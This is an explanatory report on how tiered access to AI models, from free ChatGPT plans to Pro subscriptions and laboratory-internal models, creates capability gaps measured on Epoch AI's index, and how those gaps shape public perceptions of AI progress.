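# How Tiered Access to Frontier AI Shapes Perceptions of AI Progress

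## Who uses which model

Companies that build large AI models offer them at several levels of strength, called access tiers. Which tier a person can use depends on price, the company's approval or where that person works. A student with a free ChatGPT account, a subscriber, a law firm with a corporate contract and an engineer at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, all talk about "AI", but the systems they use have quite different abilities. Tiers may therefore distort what the public, journalists, researchers and policymakers believe about current AI, and may change when people react to a new capability. People who know only the weaker models may underrate the technology, while people who use or build the strongest ones may overrate it.

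A model is the trained program that produces the answers. People use models through products such as ChatGPT, Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google), and one product usually runs on several models. Frontier models are the most capable models that exist at a given time. Some may be available only to staff at the laboratory that built them, so this report uses "public frontier" to mean the best models that outsiders can use.

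### Why companies sell tiers

Every answer takes computing power, and stronger models need more of it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged software developers $0.50 per million tokens of output from GPT-6 Luna, $10 for GPT-6 Sol and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the three. (A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.) A thousand-token answer therefore cost a twentieth of a cent with Luna and five cents with Astra. At those prices, giving a billion people one such answer a week would cost $500,000 a week with Luna and $50 million with Astra. These are list prices, not OpenAI's own costs, but the hundredfold difference helps explain why the strongest model is not free for everyone.

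Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT at OpenAI, told NPR in June 2026 that the company first introduced subscriptions to keep the site usable when demand threatened to exceed the available computing, not to make money (KBIA, *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*).

### ChatGPT from free to $500 a month

Besides the model itself, plans differ in their reasoning modes and access to agents. In a reasoning mode, the model works through a problem at length before it answers, which uses more computing. In its training material, OpenAI recommends reasoning models for debugging code or multi-step mathematics, and calls ordinary models the right starting point for most office work. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files, running code or filling in forms on a website. ChatGPT offers agents mainly in Work and Codex (the second is for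 programming), which are separate from the ordinary chat window.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), its help pages *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and RBC-Ukraine's report on the latest update, *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*, ChatGPT's personal plans in late November 2026 were roughly as follows.

| Plan | Monthly price | Model in the chat window | Reasoning | Agents |
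|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | one "Think" button | limited, in the desktop app |
| Go | $8 in the US | GPT-6 Luna | one "Think" button | in the desktop app |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 Sol | adjustable effort | Work and Codex, including Astra |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6.2 Sol, plus GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra | adjustable effort, plus the Pro option | larger allowances, and always-on agents called dots |

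The default model is the one that answers when the user doesn't choose a model. Free users have no choice. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) described them in August as limited to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. GPT-6 Luna began to replace it on 8 October, but OpenAI did not update all its pages, and at the start of December the *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna. The FAQ is probably out of date, since RBC-Ukraine also reported in late November that free users had GPT-6 Luna. Even so, free users who checked OpenAI's pages could find conflicting information about which model they were judging.

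A fallback model is the weaker model that takes over when a user reaches a limit. In June 2026, free users could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a weaker version, KBIA reported. Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before moving to a "mini" model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. In August, OpenAI dropped the limit on text chats for free users, Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported. Free users' ordinary conversations now stay on Luna, but separate limits remain for images, file uploads and data analysis.

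A router is software that decides which model, or how much reasoning, each request gets. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT could pass a hard question from the fast "Instant" model to the slower "Thinking" one, and OpenAI warned that the interface might not show this when the reasoning was brief. A user could therefore get answers of different quality in one conversation without knowing it. OpenAI has changed its approach to routing more than once. Somatirtha's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model*, citing Wired, reports that in the period of the older GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically sending Free and Go users' questions to reasoning models. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro users have had a slider for the amount of reasoning, and free users have had a Think button. These controls leave more of the choice to the user, and a free user who never presses the button is probably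 seeing only quick answers from OpenAI's cheapest current model.

Some paying users get the same chat model as free users. OpenAI's Go plan cost $8 a month in the US when TestingCatalog described its worldwide launch in January 2026. It raises the limits on things like uploads and images, but its chat window runs Luna, the same model as a free account. Plus subscribers get a stronger model. On 23 November OpenAI began moving Plus and the plans above it from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 Sol, with no date for Free and Go. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Sol followed especially difficult instructions 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6, and scored 71.7% on understanding images, compared with 47.4%. No independent party produced these numbers, as RBC-Ukraine notes.

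Even Plus subscribers may never use OpenAI's strongest public model. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Notebookcheck found that Plus included it in Work and Codex but not in chat, where it required a Pro plan. Someone who paid $20 a month and only used chat could read about Astra, have a plan that included it, and still be using a different model.

The three Pro plans differ mostly in quantity and speed. The $500 plan adds Ultrafast, a faster service for models that cheaper plans also include. GPT-6 Pro and dots set the Pro plans apart from the others. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro has been able to run several agents at once on parts of a task. Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September, run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and keeps working on a goal between conversations. At launch, dots were not available to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK,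 so access depended on location as well as price.

Free users have some access to agents. In July, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, rolls out GPT-5.6 model family* reported that the desktop app offered both Work and Codex on every plan. In August, TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) listed limited use of Work in the desktop app. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for August, free users could also set up three scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day. Only Plus and Pro users could let the agent work on websites that require a login. Turley told NPR that a future, more capable assistant might be so expensive to run that it would have to stay behind the paywall.

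Claude and Gemini also come in free and paid versions. In May 2026 Anthropic reserved Claude Opus 4.7 for paying customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Gives ChatGPT A Smarter, Sharper Default Model, Free for Everyone*. The article contrasts this with OpenAI, which had just made GPT-5.5 Instant free, though OpenAI also reserved the full GPT-5.5 for subscribers. One person KBIA interviewed paid $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together, which fits a price of about $20 for each. The finer distinctions between ChatGPT's tiers described above may not apply to Claude or Gemini.

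### Developers, employers, partners and staff

Software developers can use the models without a consumer plan, through a programming interface (API) that charges by the token. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the API on 17 November, six days before Sol came to ChatGPT. Atom Heart Magazine's *ChatGPT passa a GPT-6.2 Sol* lists the new Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Many people use this tier indirectly. OpenAI says in its training material that its models also run inside office programs, learning platforms and customer-service bots, where the name ChatGPT may not appear.

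An employee's tier depends on what the employer buys and what its administrator allows. A standard seat on OpenAI's Business plan includes 15 messages a month to GPT-6 Pro, and a premium seat includes 50 a week. On the Enterprise plan, administrators decide whether staff get a new model. Two people at different firms who both say they use "the paid ChatGPT at work" can therefore have quite different access.

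Restricted releases sit above the plans that anyone can buy. In these, a company gives a model, or some of its abilities, only to organisations it has approved. This stage can be brief. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, to Business and Pro customers a day later and to Plus subscribers within hours of that, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. Other models stay restricted, including GPT-Rosalind for the life sciences and GPT-6 Cyber for computer security.

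Employees of the laboratories have the highest tier of access, which includes internal models that outsiders cannot use, or cannot use yet. Some head start is unavoidable, because a company has to train and test a model before selling it. The length of this head start varies, and outsiders mostly depend on the company to tell them which models its staff are using.

### How many people pay

OpenAI reported one billion weekly ChatGPT users in *改进 ChatGPT 中的 GPT‑5.6 Sol,并扩大免费用户的使用权限* (2026), the Chinese edition of its 6 August announcement. KBIA put ChatGPT's subscribers at about 50 million in June. By these figures, about 5% of users pay.

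The figure is rough because the two counts are two months apart and some subscribers will not open ChatGPT in a given week. There is also no breakdown of the 50 million by plan. If it includes Go, the share of users whose subscription gets them a stronger model in the chat window is below 5%, and Pro users, who pay $100 or more, are an unknown part of that share. Turley thinks OpenAI could quadruple its paying users, which would still leave four out of five users on the free tier at today's total.

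American data show a similar pattern. About 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to the Bank of America Institute, which based the figure on the bank's customers' transactions. In a Quinnipiac poll from March, 51% of Americans said they used AI to research things they were curious about. The ratio is about one to seventeen, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts households and the other counts individuals. The number of paying households grew 10% in a year, according to KBIA, which would take the share from about 2.7% to 3%. KBIA describes this growth as fast, but it looks slow compared with how quickly the models change.

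The paying share understates how many people have access to stronger models. Employers and universities buy licences that don't appear in household bank records. OpenAI has offered students four free months of Plus, and approved academic laboratories in the US can get up to 30 Business seats free for up to a year. A subscription bought through Apple's or Google's app store may appear on a bank statement under the store's name, so a count of transactions could miss it. People also use the AI built into search engines and office software without choosing a plan, and often without knowing which model they are using.

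Subscribers also may not use everything they have access to. They may leave the reasoning slider at its lowest setting and never open Work. Paying doesn't give them a basis for comparing the paid and free versions, either. One subscriber in the KBIA report, who had never tried the free version, wondered whether his money was well spent. He asked ChatGPT and received a recommendation to keep paying.

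### A common scale for models

Measuring the gap between two tiers requires a measure that covers models from different companies and years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scores 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model at 155 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above a model at 145, but a score of 150 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 75.

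Such a score applies to a model at a particular setting, and the version in the chat window may be different. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points on its own index in November. But that was the API version at its maximum setting, whereas subscribers chat with a version tuned for everyday conversation, as the Hong Kong site unwire.hk points out in *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026). A model with the same name can also have different limits on different plans. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant could take in about 16,000 tokens of text at a time on a free account, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. A free user and a Pro user who asked it to summarise the same long report could therefore have got very different results.

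## How far free models have trailed the best ones since 2022

How far a tier trails the best models can be measured in months or in points. The access lag is the time between the first release of a capability level to anyone outside the laboratory and its arrival in that tier. The capability gap is the difference in ECI points, on a given date, between the best model available and the model the tier provides. For example, if a company starts selling a model that scores 140 in January and gives free users an equally good one in July, the access lag for that level is six months. If another company is selling a model that scores 147 by July, the capability gap for free users is seven points.

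The lag in time and the gap in points can change differently because the pace of progress varies. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A year's lag therefore means a much wider gap at the recent pace. The scores are also estimates. Epoch gives GPT-5.6 Luna 156 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 154 to 159, so a difference of a point or two means little.

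### ChatGPT's free tier from 2022 to 2025

ChatGPT had no paid plan when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, so every user had the same model. The first gap opened on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 to subscribers and left free users on GPT-3.5. Epoch scores GPT-4 at 126 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 113, a difference of 13 points.

Free users waited until 13 May 2024 for a model at GPT-4's level, an access lag of 14 months. That day OpenAI released GPT-4o and made it free within limits. GPT-4o also had the highest score of any model in Epoch's table at the time, so the capability gap dropped to zero for as long as a free user's allowance lasted. Romero (2024), in *Here's Why AI Isn't Worth My $20/Month*, wondered why anyone would still subscribe just for a higher usage limit, and had himself stopped paying.

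Reasoning models reopened the gap. Subscribers got o1-preview, which scores 136, on 12 September 2024, while the free default was still GPT-4o at 129. By December, the full o1 had widened the gap to 13 points. On 31 January 2025, four and a half months after o1-preview, OpenAI released o3-mini and let free users try it by pressing a button. It scores 141, almost level with o1. Fortune (2025) later described GPT-5 as free users' first chance to use one of OpenAI's reasoning models. This is hard to reconcile with figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said a small share of free users were already using reasoning models before GPT-5.

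That share was under 1% on a given day, according to a post by Altman that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Free users could use a strong model, but nearly all of them were still using GPT-4o. By the summer of 2025, the best model in Epoch's table, o3-pro, was 18 points ahead of GPT-4o.

GPT-5 closed that gap on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced it for all users, including free ones, and it was the highest-scoring model in Epoch's table. Free users had waited just under four months for a model as good as o3, but they got the new GPT-5 level immediately. OpenAI seems to have designed the model to be cheap enough to give away, which is partly why its best public model was free. In a post reproduced in BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*, Altman wrote that the company had mainly pushed for usefulness and affordability,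 and that it could release "much, much smarter models".

However, free users got only ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5 mini, according to BGR's *Does ChatGPT Plus Give More Accurate Answers?*. GPT-5 mini scores 146, four points lower, and paying users had had models that strong since April.

### Back and forth in 2026

Free users then fell further behind when OpenAI stopped routing their harder questions to reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* dates that change to 11 December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Instant as the new default. Epoch has no separate score for GPT-5.2 Instant, but it gives a score of 144 to GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the free default on 5 May 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released twelve days earlier, scores 162.

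The resulting gap of 18 points was wider than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first model in Epoch's table to match GPT-5.5 Instant, the new free default, was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 13 months earlier at the end of March 2025. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored six points below GPT-5, which free users had been able to use in limited amounts nine months before.

In July, how far free users trailed the best model depended on which part of ChatGPT they used. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, and Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that free users got the middle one, Terra, in Work and Codex but kept the older default in ordinary chats. Terra scores 159 in Epoch's table, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model in the table at the time, scores 162. Free users were therefore about 4 points behind the best model in Codex and 19 points behind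 it in ordinary chats.

GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the old default chat model in August and cut the gap to 6 points. Free chats now matched GPT-5.2, a level paying users had first had access to eight months earlier, in December 2025. This estimate may overstate the free model's strength, because Epoch scored the version of Luna released in July, while OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) treats the version in free chats as a separate August model.

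The table shows each step forward. It gives how many ECI points the default chat model was behind the best model in Epoch's table before the change, and how many the new free model was behind after it.

| New free model | Earlier level it matched | Access lag | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months | 13 | 0 |
| o3-mini (by button), January 2025 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 4½ months | 13 | 1 |
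| GPT-5 (ten messages per five hours), August 2025 | o3, April 2025 | just under 4 months | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 8 months | 19 | 6 |

The lags depend on which earlier model one counts from. Counting from the full o1, free users waited almost eight months, until GPT-5, because o3-mini scored slightly below o1.

GPT-6 reached paying customers in September 2026 and free users a month later, according to OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos*, but free users got only the Luna model. The more capable Astra had been out for three months by early December and still wasn't available in free chats, so free users' wait for a model at its level was still getting longer. The Epoch scores used here end in early August, before GPT-6 came out, so they can't show how many points separate the new Luna from Astra.

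A free model can also get worse within a month. On 29 October, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version did worse than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures of factual error, though still better than GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on the harder version of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Plus and Pro subscribers used this version only as a fallback.

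### Other companies, and models anyone can download

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave people without a subscription a strong reasoning model before OpenAI did. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, eleven days before OpenAI released o3-mini. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download and run it. It scores 140, ten points above GPT-4o, then the default model for free ChatGPT users, and three points below o1, which had come out five weeks before R1.

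Anthropic has kept its strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, for paying users. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 became the default for subscribers to its Max plan, which starts at $100 a month, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. It is less clear which model Google's free users had, because Epoch's table lists models rather than plans. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, scored 154 in May 2026, about 11 points above that month's free ChatGPT default. If free Gemini users had it, they were much closer to the frontier than free ChatGPT users.

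The best open-weight models set a minimum for what the public can use, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), reports a similar gap on a different index. In June the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier.

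The lag is longer in some fields. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for computer security and about seven months on a test with photos of furniture assembly. The overall lag may also be longer than measured, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

The floor set by open models is also partly theoretical, because the largest ones need expensive hardware and most people would have to use them through a company that hosts them. It is still a useful comparison for ChatGPT. In May 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download, scored 151, seven points above what free ChatGPT users had in their chats. Luna brought free chats back to around the floor in August.

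### One name for strong and weak answers

All these figures are based on the assumption that a model's name refers to a single level of capability, which was badly wrong for GPT-5. Before GPT-5, users had to pick a model from a menu, and few knew which to pick. Mollick (2025) pointed out in *Mass Intelligence* that o3 was far more capable than 4o, even though 4o looks like the higher number. By OpenAI's count, less than 7% of paying customers regularly chose o3. OpenAI built GPT-5's router to choose for users.

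The launch did raise the use of reasoning models. Altman's figures from three days later show that the daily share of free users who used one rose from under 1% to 7%, while the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. These are early numbers from the company, taken while many people were trying out a new product. Even so, they imply that 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day.

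The rest could get a much weaker model. In a post that Willison quoted, Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, complained that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within a single conversation. He cited Artificial Analysis's index, which ranked GPT-5 with high reasoning first and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning below GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. GPT-4.1 scores 138 on Epoch's scale. If GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ranks below it there too, the versions of GPT-5 differed by more than 12 points, nearly as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

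In another post that Willison quoted, Altman admitted that the router had also broken down for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" amid a user backlash, which Goldman (2025) described in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reports that Plus subscribers could send 3,000 Thinking messages a week.

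Epoch's index doesn't show this range. It gives GPT-5.5 the same score at low reasoning as at the highest setting, and Aigazine reports that Epoch now takes each model's best result across all settings. The zero in the table for August 2025 is therefore a best case, for a free user who still had messages left and whose question the router sent to the reasoning model. For someone who got a quick answer, the gap may have been 12 points or more.

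### Small gaps on easy questions, large ones on long tasks

The same two models can look almost equal on one task and very different on another. Epoch's method shows why. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results on each benchmark, which in its simplest form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI score, D is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale, and a sets how steeply results improve with capability. Take a free model at 144 and a paid one at 162, with a set to 0.2 for illustration. On an easy benchmark (D = 125) they score 98% and almost 100%. On a medium one (D = 153) they score 14% and 86%. On a very hard one (D = 185) they score about 0% and 1%. Someone who asks only easy questions, or only impossible ones, will hardly notice an 18-point gap.

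Factual questions come closest to a real case of a small difference between free and paid models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported how often answers to financial, medical and legal prompts contained at least one factual error. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default, Luna, the new free model, gave 62% fewer such answers, and Sol, the paid model, gave 68% fewer. The improvement from the old free model to the new one was about ten times as large as the remaining difference between Luna and Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI has verified these figures.

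Reasoning problems expose weak models more, but only if they are hard enough. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini, the free fallback of August 2025, solved 78% of a mock version of the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, but only 19% of the far harder problems in FrontierMath. A student checking homework could easily mistake it for a top model, though a mathematician would soon run into its limits. The tiers can also differ in how well they find information online. In November 2026 the paid GPT-6.2 Sol scored 64.5% on OpenAI's internal test of finding hard-to-locate answers, compared with 54.4% for GPT-6, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026). Free users have only the smaller version of GPT-6, so they are probably at least as far behind the new model.

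A gap in index scores can mean a much larger gap on long tasks, such as substantial programming jobs. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length. If the relation still holds, the 18-point gap of May 2026 meant that the best model could handle tasks about twelve times as long as the free default could, and the 6-point gap of August meant a little over twice as long. This conversion is rough, and METR's tasks mostly involve software.

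Direct scores for long tasks suggest that the reasoning setting can matter more than the model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, OpenAI reported a score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Luna also beat Fable 5, so it trailed Sol by less than 13.1 points. But the benchmark listing *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives the model 42% on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks at maximum reasoning and only 13% at the standard setting. The listing is second-hand and I would not rely on its exact numbers, but this threefold difference within one model is larger than any gap OpenAI reported between Luna and Sol.

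### Are free versions more than a year behind?

People often say that free versions of AI are over a year behind, and this was true of ChatGPT's chat window at two points. By the spring of 2024, free users were still on GPT-3.5, and from May to August 2026, their default was GPT-5.5 Instant. The gap was under a year in August 2025, when free users got GPT-5 on the day it came out, and a year later, when Luna put them six to eight months behind. It was also under a year for free users who opened Codex in July 2026. The available scores aren't enough to tell whether GPT-6 Luna is over a year behind.

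Mollick made the best-known case that the gap was closing. In *Mass Intelligence*, from late August 2025, he argued that confusion and cost had kept most people away from powerful AI, but that it was becoming "as accessible as a Google search". GPT-5 seemed to remove both barriers, because it was available to free users and a router chose the model for them. Less than four months after the essay, OpenAI stopped the router from sending free users to reasoning models.

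OpenAI and The Decoder argued over the same point in August 2026. The Decoder reported in a headline that OpenAI was restricting free users to Luna, its weakest model. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the previous free default and that free users' capabilities had only grown. The Decoder accepted that Luna was an improvement but replied that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. Both descriptions fit the scores. The free default rose from 113 points in early 2023 to 156 in August 2026, a score that would have placed it among the best models in the world in February 2026. But the gap between the free default and the frontier has widened and narrowed over that period, without steadily shrinking.

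Shorter waits haven't narrowed the gap, because models are now improving faster. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so a 14-month wait like the one for GPT-4 would put a free user about 7 points behind. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, an eight-month wait puts them about 9 points behind.

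## How people judge AI from the version they use

Several well-known commentators argue that free access makes the public underestimate AI. They rarely spell out every step, but the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Free users get weaker answers than the best models would give them.
2. They don't know that stronger versions exist, or don't know how different those versions are.
3. They treat the version they know as a fair sample of AI in general.
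4. They don't revise that impression later, when models improve.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Someone who gets weak answers but knows better models exist can hold off judging AI as a whole. Someone who forms a low opinion but changes it when the free model improves is wrong for only a few months.

### Mollick, Shumer and Karpathy

Ethan Mollick made an early version of the argument in December 2023, when free ChatGPT users had GPT-3.5 and subscribers had GPT-4. When he asked audiences what they had used, almost everyone raised a hand for free ChatGPT and almost no one did for GPT-4. He increasingly thought that OpenAI was causing people to miss why a minority of users found the technology so important by giving away the "bad" AI. The show of hands is evidence of what his audiences had used, but the effect on their beliefs was his impression. By August 2025, Mollick was much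 more optimistic about what free users could get.

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing company OthersideAI, took the argument to a far larger audience in February 2026 with *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He wrote that the free version was over a year behind the paid one, and that judging AI by it was like judging smartphones by a flip phone. Some of his other explanations apply to subscribers too. He warned that apps often start on a faster, weaker model, so people who pay still have to find the best one in the menu. He also wrote that many people ask only quick questions, as if they were using Google, and that others tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024, were rightly unimpressed, and still hold that opinion.

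According to Shumer, anyone who still doubts that AI is improving hasn't used the current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is relying on an experience from 2024. He leaves out people who have used the current models seriously and found them inadequate, whose experience would be the best evidence against his claim.

He also sells AI software, so he is not a neutral witness. In *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, Eadicicco reported for CNN that some experts doubted his account of an AI building a finished app unaided, partly because he was vague about the model and the app. He told CNN that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was of "medium to high complexity". In 2024, he apologised after researchers accused him of exaggerating how well his company's own model performed.

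In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. People who share a view of what AI can do may therefore still disagree sharply about its consequences.

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team who later directed AI at Tesla, gave two reasons for the growing gap in how people understood AI. He thought many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it influence their views too much. He also thought the latest improvements were mostly in areas that ordinary users never see, even if they pay $200 a month.

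### Why subscribers may see little change

Karpathy's second cause is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the result. Programmers already write unit tests, small programs that check whether code does its job, so every attempt at a coding task can get a clear pass or fail. There is no equally clear test of whether a condolence letter is well written or advice is wise. Karpathy also said that technical work is worth more to business customers, and that companies therefore assign more staff to it.

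James Landay, who co-founded Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told CNN something similar. He said code suits AI because a machine can run it to test whether it works, and many people's jobs aren't like that. He and Karpathy seem to agree about the facts, but Karpathy was using them to explain why ordinary users miss the progress, while Landay was arguing that Shumer shouldn't expect other professions to follow programming.

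Most chatbot use is not technical. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 42% of chatbot users used them to search for information, 25% for entertainment and 20% for medical advice (The Next Web, 2026). Someone who upgrades from a free plan and keeps asking about recipes and holidays may notice little improvement. They could be right about AI's progress on recipes, but they would be wrong to assume that AI had improved just as little at programming. If Karpathy is right, giving everyone the best model for free would not be enough to correct the public's impression.

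### Asking ChatGPT's voice mode about the car wash

In spring 2026, viral videos showed ChatGPT's voice mode fumbling simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash (drive, because the car has to be there). Willison (2026) explained that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which he thought many people didn't realise. When he asked it for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, it answered April 2024, which suggested a model from the time of GPT-4o. Models can be wrong about their own cutoffs, so this isn't proof, but Karpathy also described the voice mode as outdated.

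If the voice model was roughly as strong as GPT-4o, it was about 33 ECI points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released later that month. Karpathy pointed out that while voice mode was failing at these questions, OpenAI's best paid Codex model could spend an hour reorganising an entire code base.

The people in the videos got a weak answer from an old model. Viewers could not easily tell it was old, and many probably assumed it was new because, as Willison put it, it feels like the AI you can talk to should be the smartest. The failure therefore looked like a failure of "AI", or at least of ChatGPT. A video can also keep circulating after the company has replaced the model.

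*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) found that 65% of Americans who used language models had held a spoken conversation with one, and 34% did so regularly. These figures cover all companies and predate the videos by a year.

The example also doesn't fit a simple contrast between free and paid users. Willison didn't distinguish between plans, so subscribers who mostly talked to ChatGPT may have had the same experience. People who only watched the videos were judging AI by a version that someone else had access to.

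### Are the answers weaker, and do users know?

Free users usually get weaker models, but the gap has ranged from zero to 19 points. Shumer's estimate of a gap of more than a year is harder to defend. Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) called it "provably false" and argued that the state of the art was still free. The available scores aren't enough to tell whether the estimate was right for ChatGPT's chat window that February. The gap was probably smaller for Claude. Within about a week of Shumer's essay, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 and said the model came closer to the Opus models, which the company reserved for paying customers. CNN gave this as an example of why Landay saw no big difference between free and paid AI.

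Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, did see a big difference. He compared the free tier to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid tier to a seasoned one. He told CNN that free AI can write summaries and give surprisingly good advice, but that he wouldn't use it as a lawyer or even a paralegal. He and Landay may have had different tasks in mind.

There is less evidence on whether users know about stronger models than the ones they use. Few subscribers regularly chose o3 before GPT-5, which may be because they didn't know how good it was or because they didn't want to wait for its slower answers. If many subscribers overlooked a strong model they could use, free users are unlikely to know much about models they can't.

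People notice when a model changes, but that doesn't show they can tell which model is stronger. When GPT-5 replaced the older ChatGPT models in August 2025, there was an uproar. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* attributes it partly to how much users of very large products hate change. GPT-5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4o, the previous free default, though some users had good reason to complain, given the router's early faults. A better test would show people unlabelled answers from two models and ask which came from the stronger one.

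### From one answer to "AI"

How far people generalise from what they see is easier to study. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The quantity of interest is the change in belief:

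change = b(x | x′) − b(x)

where b(x) is the person's first estimate for question x, and b(x | x′) is their estimate after seeing the answer to question x′. The researchers collected almost 19,000 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the change was zero. People who saw a model fail at one thing did not usually conclude that it would fail at something unrelated. This is evidence against the simplest version of the access argument, that one silly answer convinces people AI is useless.

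Other research suggests that people generalise more broadly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. One possible explanation for the difference is that people infer little from a single answer about something unrelated, but form a general impression of how clever the system is after a longer series of answers.

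The difficulty of the task an AI gets wrong also affects how people judge it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people gave lower estimates of accuracy after errors on "easy" tasks than after errors on "hard" ones. The car wash question is very easy, so those videos may have damaged ChatGPT's reputation more than a failed calculus problem would have.

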